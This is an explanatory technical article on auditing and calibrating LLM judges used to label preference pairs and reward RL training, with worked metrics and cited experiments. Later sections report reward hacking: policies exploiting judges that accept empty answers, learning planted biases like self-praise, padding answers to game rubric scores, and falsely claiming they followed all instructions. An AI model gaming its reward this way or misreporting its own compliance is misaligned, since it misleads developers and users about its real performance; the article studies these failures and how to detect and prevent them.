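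But correct labels don't guarantee a better policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. It starts with equal probabilities and an average reward of 1.0. When the three possible pairs occur equally often in the data, DPO raises the average reward to 1.17. With a different mix of pairs, it lowers the average reward to 0.90 and makes the best answer the least likely, even though the preferences behind the data match the order of the true rewards.

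A language model has billions of parameters, so its conflicts are milder, but its answers also share weights, so the mix of pairs can still matter. Filters help to set that mix. A developer who trains on the best and worst answer to every prompt can ignore the judge's scale. But if the developer keeps only prompts that meet a minimum score or margin, a judge that is two points more generous on one kind of prompt also gives that kind more influence over the policy.

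## Measuring and correcting the judge

Auditing the judge takes five steps:

1. Draw answers or pairs from the policy and run the judge on them exactly as the pipeline does, with the same prompt, rubrics and number of judgments.
2. Label them without looking at the judge's scores.
3. Compare the scores with the labels, overall and within groups such as subject and answer length.
4. Repair the prompt or rubric where the errors point to a cause, and fit a correction to the scores on part of the audit set.
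5. Test the corrected judge on the rest.

### Drawing and labelling the audit set

The right sample to label depends on how the pipeline uses the judge's scores. To estimate how many DPO labels are wrong, a developer should label pairs that the selection rule picked, because best-and-worst pairs contain fewer errors than random ones. To set a minimum score, it is more useful to label single answers, with extra ones near the cut-off. In both cases, one answer or pair per prompt is best. Answers to the same prompt tend to share errors, so 200 answers to 25 prompts provide less evidence than 200 answers to 200 prompts.

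If the judge agrees with a share $p$ of $n$ labels, the 95% interval around that share is about $\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% agreement this gives:

| Labelled items | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 800 | ±2.8 points |

If a judge agrees with the labels on 80% of 200 pairs, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 86%. That estimate is precise enough to reject a poor judge but not to choose between two good ones.

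An answer key or unit tests can supply the labels for some tasks, and people have to supply the rest. At least two people should label part of the set independently, to show how often careful readers agree. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency that speeds up labelling by showing reviewers a first judge's verdict and highlighting the relevant claims. Reviewers must pick a label themselves rather than approve the verdict. Seeing the verdict can still pull their labels towards the judge's and inflate the measured agreement, so an audit should hide it.

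The tool uses a judge's scores only if its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, is above 0.5. With two equally common labels, random guessing gets about 0.5, so a judge can pass by doing only slightly better than chance. Tan and colleagues expect teams to set their own threshold. They also warn that teams who re-evaluate after every small change may skip a large labelling task, so a smaller audit that they do carry out can be the better choice.

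### A worked example

Suppose a judge estimates the probability that each of 200 answers is correct, and the labels show the following:

| Judge's score | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 85 | 68 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 16 | 16% |

If a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the judge accepts 100 answers, of which 76 are correct, and rejects 100, of which 84 are wrong.

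*Agreement* is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here $(76+84)/200$, or 80%. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would agree with 95% of the labels.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge gave its verdicts at random in the same proportions. In the example, 46% of answers are correct and the judge accepts half, so $p_e=0.46\times0.5+0.54\times0.5=0.5$ and kappa is 0.60. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. Kappa doesn't account for the judge's confidence or distinguish random errors from a consistent bias. It also tends to be lower when one label is rare, so kappas from different kinds of data aren't directly comparable.

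*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.82. AUROC measures only ranking, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves it the same. It usually pools answers from different prompts, so a judge can get a high AUROC by recognising which prompts are easy, even if it can't rank the candidates for a single prompt.

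The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the truth, with correct answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. Lower is better. The judge gets 0.175, and a constant guess of 0.46 would get 0.248. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so a poor result could come from either. *Log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, penalises confident errors more heavily. In the example, the 17 wrong answers that scored 0.98 account for more than half of the log loss.

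*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers with similar scores into bins and averages the gap between score and truth:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_b-\text{share correct}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The example gives $0.425\times0.18+0.075\times0.27+0.5\times0.06=0.127$. A judge that gave every answer 0.46 would have an ECE of zero, although it couldn't rank them at all. ECE also depends on the bins. If a bin holds only 20 answers and half of such answers are correct in the long run, the observed share will be about nine points off on average by chance alone. A developer should therefore report ECE next to the Brier score and AUROC, and never choose a judge by ECE alone.

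### Reading kappa against human agreement

Whether a kappa of 0.5 is good depends on how well people agree on the same task. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote briefs from packets of military planning documents, and a judge, gpt-5.6, marked each brief against pass/fail criteria written by experts. To check the judge, four trained planners each independently decided the same 190 pass/fail questions, seeing only what the judge had seen. Kappa between pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 and averaged 0.43. The judge agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.54.

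The judge was about as reliable as one more expert, or slightly less. The comparison in which it seems to beat the experts favours it, because a majority of four people is less noisy than one person. The 0.54 also leaves out 26 verdicts on which the planners split two against two, and these were probably the hardest. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared the judge with one planner at a time, its kappa averaged 0.40. Against the majority of three planners, the judge averaged 0.46 and the fourth planner averaged 0.52.

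The overall figure hid low agreement on the most serious mistakes, where kappa was only 0.21 across 22 verdicts. In their notes, the planners traced this to a confusing convention in which "pass" meant that the brief did contain the mistake. Thirteen criteria turned out to be worded the other way round. Adjusting the scores would not have fixed this, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected the criteria before the main evaluation.

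Two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, agreed less with the planners' majority, with kappas of 0.43 and 0.34. Yet all three judges ranked ten models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. Many errors cancel in each model's average because it covers thousands of verdicts, but a preference pair depends on only a few. A judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may therefore not be good enough to label pairs.

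### Noise between repeat runs

A judge can give different verdicts on identical text. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) used Kimi K3 to decide which of their Tamil model's replies were usable. It graded the same 100 replies four times and counted 57, 46, 49 and 52 as usable, even at temperature zero. Thirteen verdicts changed between the first two runs, all on borderline replies, so 12 must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way.

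The first count made this version of the model look 12 points better than an earlier one, and that lead was one reason for choosing it for a public preview. The three later runs averaged 49. Choosing the version with the highest count favours whichever one the judge happened to score too high. Kumaresan and colleagues now report the mean of several runs and treat differences of a few points on 100 replies as inconclusive.

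A developer can measure this noise by running the judge twice on the audit set and counting the changed verdicts. If 13% of the verdicts change, the two runs can't average more than 93.5% accuracy, because only one of two opposite verdicts can be right. A low count doesn't prove the judge is accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake.

A smaller version of the test can run throughout training. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) had the judge score 20 fixed steps from mathematics solutions and 20 from tool-use tasks, each five times at different points in training. Only two of the 40 ever received a different score. Fixed items like these can show that the judge has changed, for example because a provider has updated the model, but not whether it still scores the policy's newer answers correctly.

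### Testing for bias

#### Order

To test for order bias, the developer runs each comparison in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. Judges that see one answer at a time have the same problem, because the options "correct" and "incorrect" also have an order. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found that a judge built on Qwen3.8-27B lost 5.4 points of accuracy on single answers from the PPE benchmark and 8.8 points on the pairs in RM-Bench when it saw only one order. A version trained to answer multiple-choice questions lost at most 0.8 points.

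#### Length

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better. In MA-Bench, the rank correlation between the length of a model's briefs and the model's score was 0.70 with no word limit and 0.26 with a limit of 3,000 words. Longer briefs had room for more of the required points, so better content may explain at least part of the higher correlation.

A better test compares answers with the same trusted label. If long wrong answers score higher than short wrong answers, the judge is rewarding length itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor found the opposite in one of their training runs, where the correlation between length and reward among wrong answers was −0.48. The equivalent test for pairs is to count how often the judge prefers the longer answer when people consider the two equally good.

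#### Self-preference

A judge may favour answers from its own model family. A high score for its own family isn't enough to show this, since that family may simply be better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore used a second judge from another company as a comparison:

$$\text{excess}=(A_{\text{own}}-B_{\text{own}})-(A_{\text{other}}-B_{\text{other}})$$

$A$ and $B$ are the average scores from the two judges, "own" means models from judge A's family, and "other" means models from all other families. If A scores its own family 0.05 higher than B does, and scores other families 0.04 higher, the excess is 0.01. Across three pairs of judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the excess ranged from −0.029 to +0.005 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, so none of the judges noticeably favoured its own family.

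This is reassuring for judges that check specific criteria, but it is weaker evidence about open-ended comparisons, where taste has more influence. When all the candidates come from one policy, self-preference should raise their scores by similar amounts, which affects whether they pass a minimum score much more than how they rank. Self-preference is a greater danger when the candidates come from several models and one of those models is related to the judge.

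### Correcting the scores

#### Averaging over orders

If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%. Averaging largely cancels a fixed preference for one position, but not other biases.

#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling changes a probability $s$ with two fitted numbers:

$$r=\sigma\!\big(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\big),\qquad \text{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

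If $a$ is below 1, scores move away from 0 and 1, which corrects overconfidence. A negative $b$ lowers every score, which corrects leniency. The fit minimizes log loss on the labelled answers over $a$ and $b$. For the 200 answers in the example, it gives $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.56$. A score of 0.98 has a logit of 3.89, so the corrected score is $\sigma(0.5\times3.89-0.56)=0.80$. The other two scores become 0.53 and 0.16. All three now match the shares of correct answers because the example's numbers lie exactly on a Platt curve, which real data rarely do.

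| Measure | Raw scores | Corrected scores | Constant guess of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.154 | 0.248 |
| ECE | 0.127 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the same answers used to fit the correction, so they overstate how well it works. A fair test needs held-out answers. If the audit set is small, the developer can divide it into five parts, fit the correction on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

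Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as $a$ is positive. It can therefore improve filters, soft labels and rewards, but it doesn't change which responses are paired as best and worst when no threshold is used, so it can't correct mislabelled pairs.

Old thresholds also stop working once the scores are corrected. In the example, a filter that keeps answers scoring above 0.85 would keep 85 answers before the correction and none after it. Afrin and Shihab saw this effect when they accepted every answer that scored at least 0.5. After Platt scaling, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from their decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73, although Platt scaling usually improves the Brier score.

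*Temperature scaling* is the special case with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, which leaves only the temperature $T$ to fit. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a temperature of 1.75 was enough to give near-perfect calibration for a small classifier that compares answers with a reference. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence but can't correct a judge that is too lenient overall.

#### Isotonic regression and length

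Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing corrected scores that best fit the labels, without assuming a fixed curve. Suppose equal numbers of answers score 6, 7 and 8, and 50%, 40% and 70% of them, respectively, are good. A higher score can't get a lower corrected value, so the method merges the first two groups and gives both 45%. This creates a tie between 6 and 7, which can remove pairs from the data.

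Isotonic regression's flexibility is risky with few labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested corrections for combined scores from several judges. Platt scaling was the most reliable default, while isotonic regression memorised the calibration labels when the scores took only a few distinct values. Isotonic regression can also narrow the gaps between scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judge models gave diagnoses lower scores than expert panels did on a five-point scale. An isotonic fit to 330 expert scores raised the judges' scores but also brought them closer together, because none could go above 5. A filter that requires a two-point gap would then keep fewer pairs.

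A correction can reorder candidates if it uses information besides the score. Suppose 80% of the short answers with a score of 8 are good, but only 60% of the long ones are. A correction that includes length would rank a short 8 above a long 8, and might also rank a short 7 above a long 8. Unlike a limit on length differences, this correction lets long answers keep their advantage where the trusted labels show they are better.

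Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit an isotonic correction in this way, with answer length as an optional second input. They tested it on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, using GPT-5 as the source of trusted labels. With GPT-5 labels for only 5% of the data, the corrected scores ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The 95% confidence intervals from uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 repeats, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the correction contained it about 95% of the time. These results are for ranking whole policies by average quality, which is easier than ranking the candidate responses to one prompt.

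They also check whether a correction fitted on one policy works for another. They label a small sample of the new policy's answers and test whether the average difference between the label and the corrected score is zero. Three of the four other policies passed. The fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, failed because its answers were on average 0.31 worse than their corrected scores implied. The same test can be run separately on long and short answers, or on each subject.

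Landesberg and Narayan tried reweighting an old policy's answers to resemble a new policy's, instead of generating new ones. This put policies in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance, because the old policy rarely wrote the kind of answer the new one typically gives. This is another reason to draw the audit set from the current policy.

### Estimating the true rate from known error rates

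A developer who wants to know what share of a batch is really correct can start from the judge's two error rates. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the batch is correct, the judge accepts

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

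In the worked example, $q_1$ is 76/92, or 0.83, and $q_0$ is 84/108, or 0.78. If the judge accepts 30% of a new batch, about 13% of the batch is correct. If it accepts 80%, about 96% of the batch is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw acceptance rates generally overstate the share of correct answers in weak batches and understate it in strong ones. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the two errors cancel out when 75% of answers are correct.

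Uncertainty from the audit set carries over to the estimate. With the 200 labels in the example, the 13% estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, no matter how many new answers the judge scores. Lee and colleagues reduce the margin by labelling a small pilot sample and using it to choose how many more correct and wrong answers to label. For a batch with few correct answers, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so labelling a wrong answer reduces the margin more than labelling a correct one.

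*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models. The formula divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which is small for a weak judge, so a mismatch in the error rates causes a larger error in the estimate. Suppose half of a new model's answers are correct and the judge's specificity on that model's answers is ten points lower than in the audit. The estimate is then about 8 points too high if the divisor is 0.6, and 25 points too high if it is 0.2.

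This method corrects an average, such as the share of correct answers in each training round. It doesn't identify the misjudged answers, so it can't repair individual pairs.

### Calibrated rewards in training

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a judge stays calibrated while a policy trains on its scores. They used GRPO rather than preference pairs. Their judge, FxAI-DM, is the version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to answer multiple-choice questions. It reads a mathematics problem and an answer, without a reference answer, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. It writes no text, so each judgment is quick.

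They asked every question with the options in both orders, averaged the two probabilities and applied Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models wrote to problems from the MATH data set, and got $a=1.04$ and $b=-0.56$. Because $a$ is close to 1, the correction mostly shifts the log-odds down, turning a raw 0.5 into 0.36 and a raw 0.9 into 0.85. They left the correction unchanged throughout training.

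The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per step for 100 steps. The version of GRPO used doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards, so the size of the differences between rewards affects training directly. One comparison run used a softmax judge, which reads the probabilities that the original Qwen3.8-27B gives to the letters of the two options. It had the same prompt, order averaging and calibration labels. Other runs used the answer key or random rewards.

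| Reward | MATH500 (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 837 |
| Random | 72.8 | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | 856 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 1,049 |

Training with FxAI-DM's reward worked about as well as training with the answer key. Answers grew longer in both runs, which suggests that the policy learned to reason at greater length rather than to exploit a bias in the judge. FxAI-DM's 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge may be noise. Its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, each reward had only one training run, and two tests of the same trained model differed by almost a point.

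FxAI-DM was better calibrated than the softmax judge on the policy's own answers. Over 25,600 answers, its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge, and its Brier score was 0.077, compared with 0.106. FxAI-DM's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. Reward hacking would have pushed the reward above the true accuracy, though 100 steps may be too few for that to develop.

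The experiment doesn't show that calibration itself improved the policy, because both judges had Platt scaling and no run used uncorrected scores. FxAI-DM also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943, which may be why its reward helped.

The pooled AUROC also doesn't show how hard it is to find the best candidate. When exactly one of eight answers was correct, FxAI-DM gave it the highest score 59% of the time, and the softmax judge did so 52% of the time. In the other 41% of those groups, a best-and-worst rule based on FxAI-DM's scores would have labeled a wrong answer as chosen. Such groups had limited influence on the GRPO runs, partly because the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of all groups.

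After calibration on 100 labels, FxAI-DM had a better Brier score than a conventional reward model on single answers from PPE (0.184 against 0.217). But the reward model, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs, had a better score on the preference pairs in RM-Bench (0.079 against 0.160).

### Why the correction failed on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, FxAI-DM gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and its ECE rose to 0.11. The policy improved from 72.2% to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. With only one run, this gap could also be noise.

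This is partly because a score's meaning depends on how common correct answers are. In the domain used to fit the correction, 36% of answers were correct. Suppose the judge gives a certain score to half of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 answers, 360 are correct and 640 are wrong, so 180 correct and about 45 wrong answers get that score, and 80% of them are correct. If only 17% of answers are correct, 85 correct and about 58 wrong answers get the same score, and only 59% of them are correct. The judge scores correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but the corrected score of 0.8 is now much too high.

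The same effect helps explain why the rewards were slightly too low on the full training set, where the policy had solved more than two thirds of the problems at least half the time. It doesn't explain why the judge also ranked answers less well on the hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.89.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but haven't tried it. They did test refits in two other domains, science questions and code. The table shows ECE for FxAI-DM.

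| Domain | Uncorrected | Fitted on MATH | Refitted on 100 labels from the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 |

The fit on MATH slightly improved FxAI-DM but made the softmax judge worse in both domains. The new labels helped most with code, where only 74% of the answers with uncorrected scores above 0.9 were correct. A judge that reads a program without running it can easily miss a case where the program fails. Refitting lowers these high scores, but finding the faulty programs still requires unit tests.

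Afrin and Shihab show that even fewer labels can help. They tested eight small judge models on eight kinds of task, fitting corrections on one task and applying them to another. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases when fitted on a different task, but in only 12% when fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Temperature scaling was safer, making the score worse in 13% of cases when fitted on a different task and 9% when fitted on the 16 labels. Corrections from a different task did more harm to better judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the same task improved the score by the same amount.

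They also tried to adapt the old fit to the new task without new labels. Giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new task made no difference, because the two sets of questions barely overlapped. Adjusting for an estimated change in the share of correct answers made the scores worse on average. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task or an assumption about what stays the same.

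## How judge errors show in the trained model

A judge's mistake affects training only when the policy writes answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference. Some of these judges accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket, as correct. Suppose a policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $p$ of them are empty in one particular way, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of those. The judge then wrongly rewards

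$$N\,p\,f$$

answers per step, a number that Lyu and colleagues call the *exposure* of the mistake. With 256 answers per step, 2% of them empty and 60% of those accepted, the exposure is about 3.

GRPO makes rewarded answers more likely in later steps. In 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main training runs, the policy exploited a mistake. The first mistake to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. A mistake spread after the judge had rewarded a few hundred answers containing it, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time it took to spread.

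Lyu and colleagues found only 19 of these empty answers among 174,760 from an untrained policy, so they planted more in the fine-tuning data before the main training. Three runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which mistake spreads first than about how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which follows from the way GRPO rescales rewards. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a rescaled reward of 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it more strongly.

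A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does little to predict whether policies will exploit its errors. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted one kind of empty answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, policies exploited this error in all three runs with the more accurate judge and in one run with the other. An audit set drawn from the starting policy would contain almost no such answers, so a developer should add some deliberately bad ones.

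Subtler judge biases can also carry over to the trained model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus for answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation tended to start earlier when good answers already had the feature more often than bad ones, because rewarding real quality then made the feature more common too.

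IFBench uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's IFBench score from 31.7 to 23.7, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares chat answers, the policy trained with the bonus went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the drop in instruction following.

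### Why the score alone can't reveal it

The judge's score rises when the policy's answers improve, but also when the policy exploits the judge's mistakes. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the training loop. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept climbing to 72%.

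The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence, because the stronger judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain the stronger judge's scores falling while the other's rise. The stronger judge could still have errors that grow as the policy changes, so benchmarks with known answers are better evidence where they exist.

As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same subset for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer earns reward every time. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly differed in medicine, at 31.5% with the remedy and 31.2% without. In science they were 69.8% and 67.5%, both far above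 the late scores. Stopping at the peak therefore helps more than the remedy, if the developer has the resources to find it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured, at regular intervals, what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger judges. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

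Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In about a third of cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. The judges also credited claims the answer only implied, or text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help both strong and weak judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

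$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the policy's average log probability per token for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

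### One round of DPO compared with GRPO

Yu and colleagues argue that judge errors only add noise when the set of answers is fixed, but that systematic errors become an incentive in online reinforcement learning. This understates the risk for DPO, since a policy trained on a fixed set with biased labels also learns the bias. A single round of DPO lacks feedback because the judge scores only answers from the starting policy, so its mistakes about answers the policy begins to write later never enter the data.

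DPO and GRPO differ here more in when the judging happens than in how much of it there is. For DPO, Liu and Wang sampled eight candidates per prompt, about 173,000 answers in total, all from the starting policy. For GRPO, they sampled six per prompt, about 130,000 in total, but spread them over roughly 540 steps and updated the policy after each step.

Suppose the starting policy claims in 1 of 541 answers that it has followed all the instructions, as Liu and Wang's did on IFEval. Only 1.5% of prompts would then have such a claim among their eight candidates. Even if the judge always preferred that candidate, at most about 320 pairs would train the policy to make the claim. GRPO would also sample few such claims at first, about one every two steps. But rewarding them makes them more common, and if they reached one answer in ten, the judge would score 24 in every step.

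DPO is safer only for faults that start out rare. If the chosen answers often have a feature that the rejected ones lack, DPO can exaggerate it, as it did in the model that learned to write 81 headings.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which the reward model then overrates. DPO scores no new answers during training, and in the paper's tests it beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But DPO did worse than a version of reinforcement learning that corrects for the overrating. The paper attributes DPO's weaker result to its inability to explore new answers.

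### A policy that claims its own compliance

Liu and Wang provide the clearest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both methods, using Rubric-ARM, the pairwise judge from Xu and colleagues. In the table, the loose version of IFEval also accepts answers that fail the strict version but pass once their first line, last line or bold and italic marks are removed.

| Test | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
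|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Arena-Hard, corrected for style | 53.1 | 53.4 | 55.6 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.1 | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| IFEval, loose | 74.5 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| MulDimIF | 51.7 | 54.4 | 39.3 |
| IFBench | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The GRPO policy gained nine points on Arena-Hard and lost almost nine on strict IFEval. Of its 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or assessment of the answer, up from 10 before training. 56 of those endings included an explicit claim that the answer followed the instructions, up from 1. The policy also opened 117 answers with a heading or bold line, up from 17.

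These additions can break the rules the response claims to follow. For example, a closing line that begins "This response" violates a request for only lowercase letters. The policy failed 63% of MulDimIF's capitalization rules, up from 4%. On IFEval, removing the additions restored 12 points and brought the policy slightly above its starting score on the loose test, so most of the drop there came from text around the answer.

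The DPO policy improved slightly on all six tests with the same judge. Liu and Wang did not report how often the policy claimed compliance, but its higher strict IFEval score makes a similar habit unlikely. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the DPO loss also included a term for imitating the chosen answers, while the GRPO run had only a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model.

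GRPO alone doesn't explain the result either. When ReVeR was the judge, the GRPO policy claimed compliance in only 2 of its 541 answers, and its strict IFEval score rose to 76.0. A claim in the text can't change what ReVeR's programs count. But the policy trained with Rubric-RM, which has no programs, made only 1 such claim, although it failed 34% of the capitalization rules. Rubric-RM is a less accurate judge than Rubric-ARM on test pairs, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have produced the worse policy.

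*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes the same habit in another project, where answers began to include lines such as "all instructions are followed". A verifier trained for the task reduced the problem. The developers also added two criteria to every rubric to discourage odd artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and this stopped the problem in their experiments.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can lead to worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy they trained with a strong judge to the untrained model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kind of judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. They suspect that the rubrics caused this.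 About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and under 9% covered factual errors or unwanted content.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points. Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics raised its *coverage*, the score on criteria written for each question like those used in training, from 26.6 to 32.1. Its *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

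In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can make up for a missing referral. The study tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, which is no more than noise, since a paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

#### Grouping the criteria

The remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of the task. In medical advice, these might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, group $k$ scores

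$$s_k=\prod_{i\in k} q_i$$

so a single failure removes all of that group's points. A model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that also sets the group to zero.

When a group's points require meeting every criterion, the policy gains far more reward by completing a nearly finished group than by meeting easy criteria in several groups. Suppose a group has five criteria, and the policy meets four of them independently, each half the time. Meeting the fifth then earns the group's points only about 6% of the time. If the policy meets each of those four 90% of the time, meeting the fifth earns the points 66% of the time.

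| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

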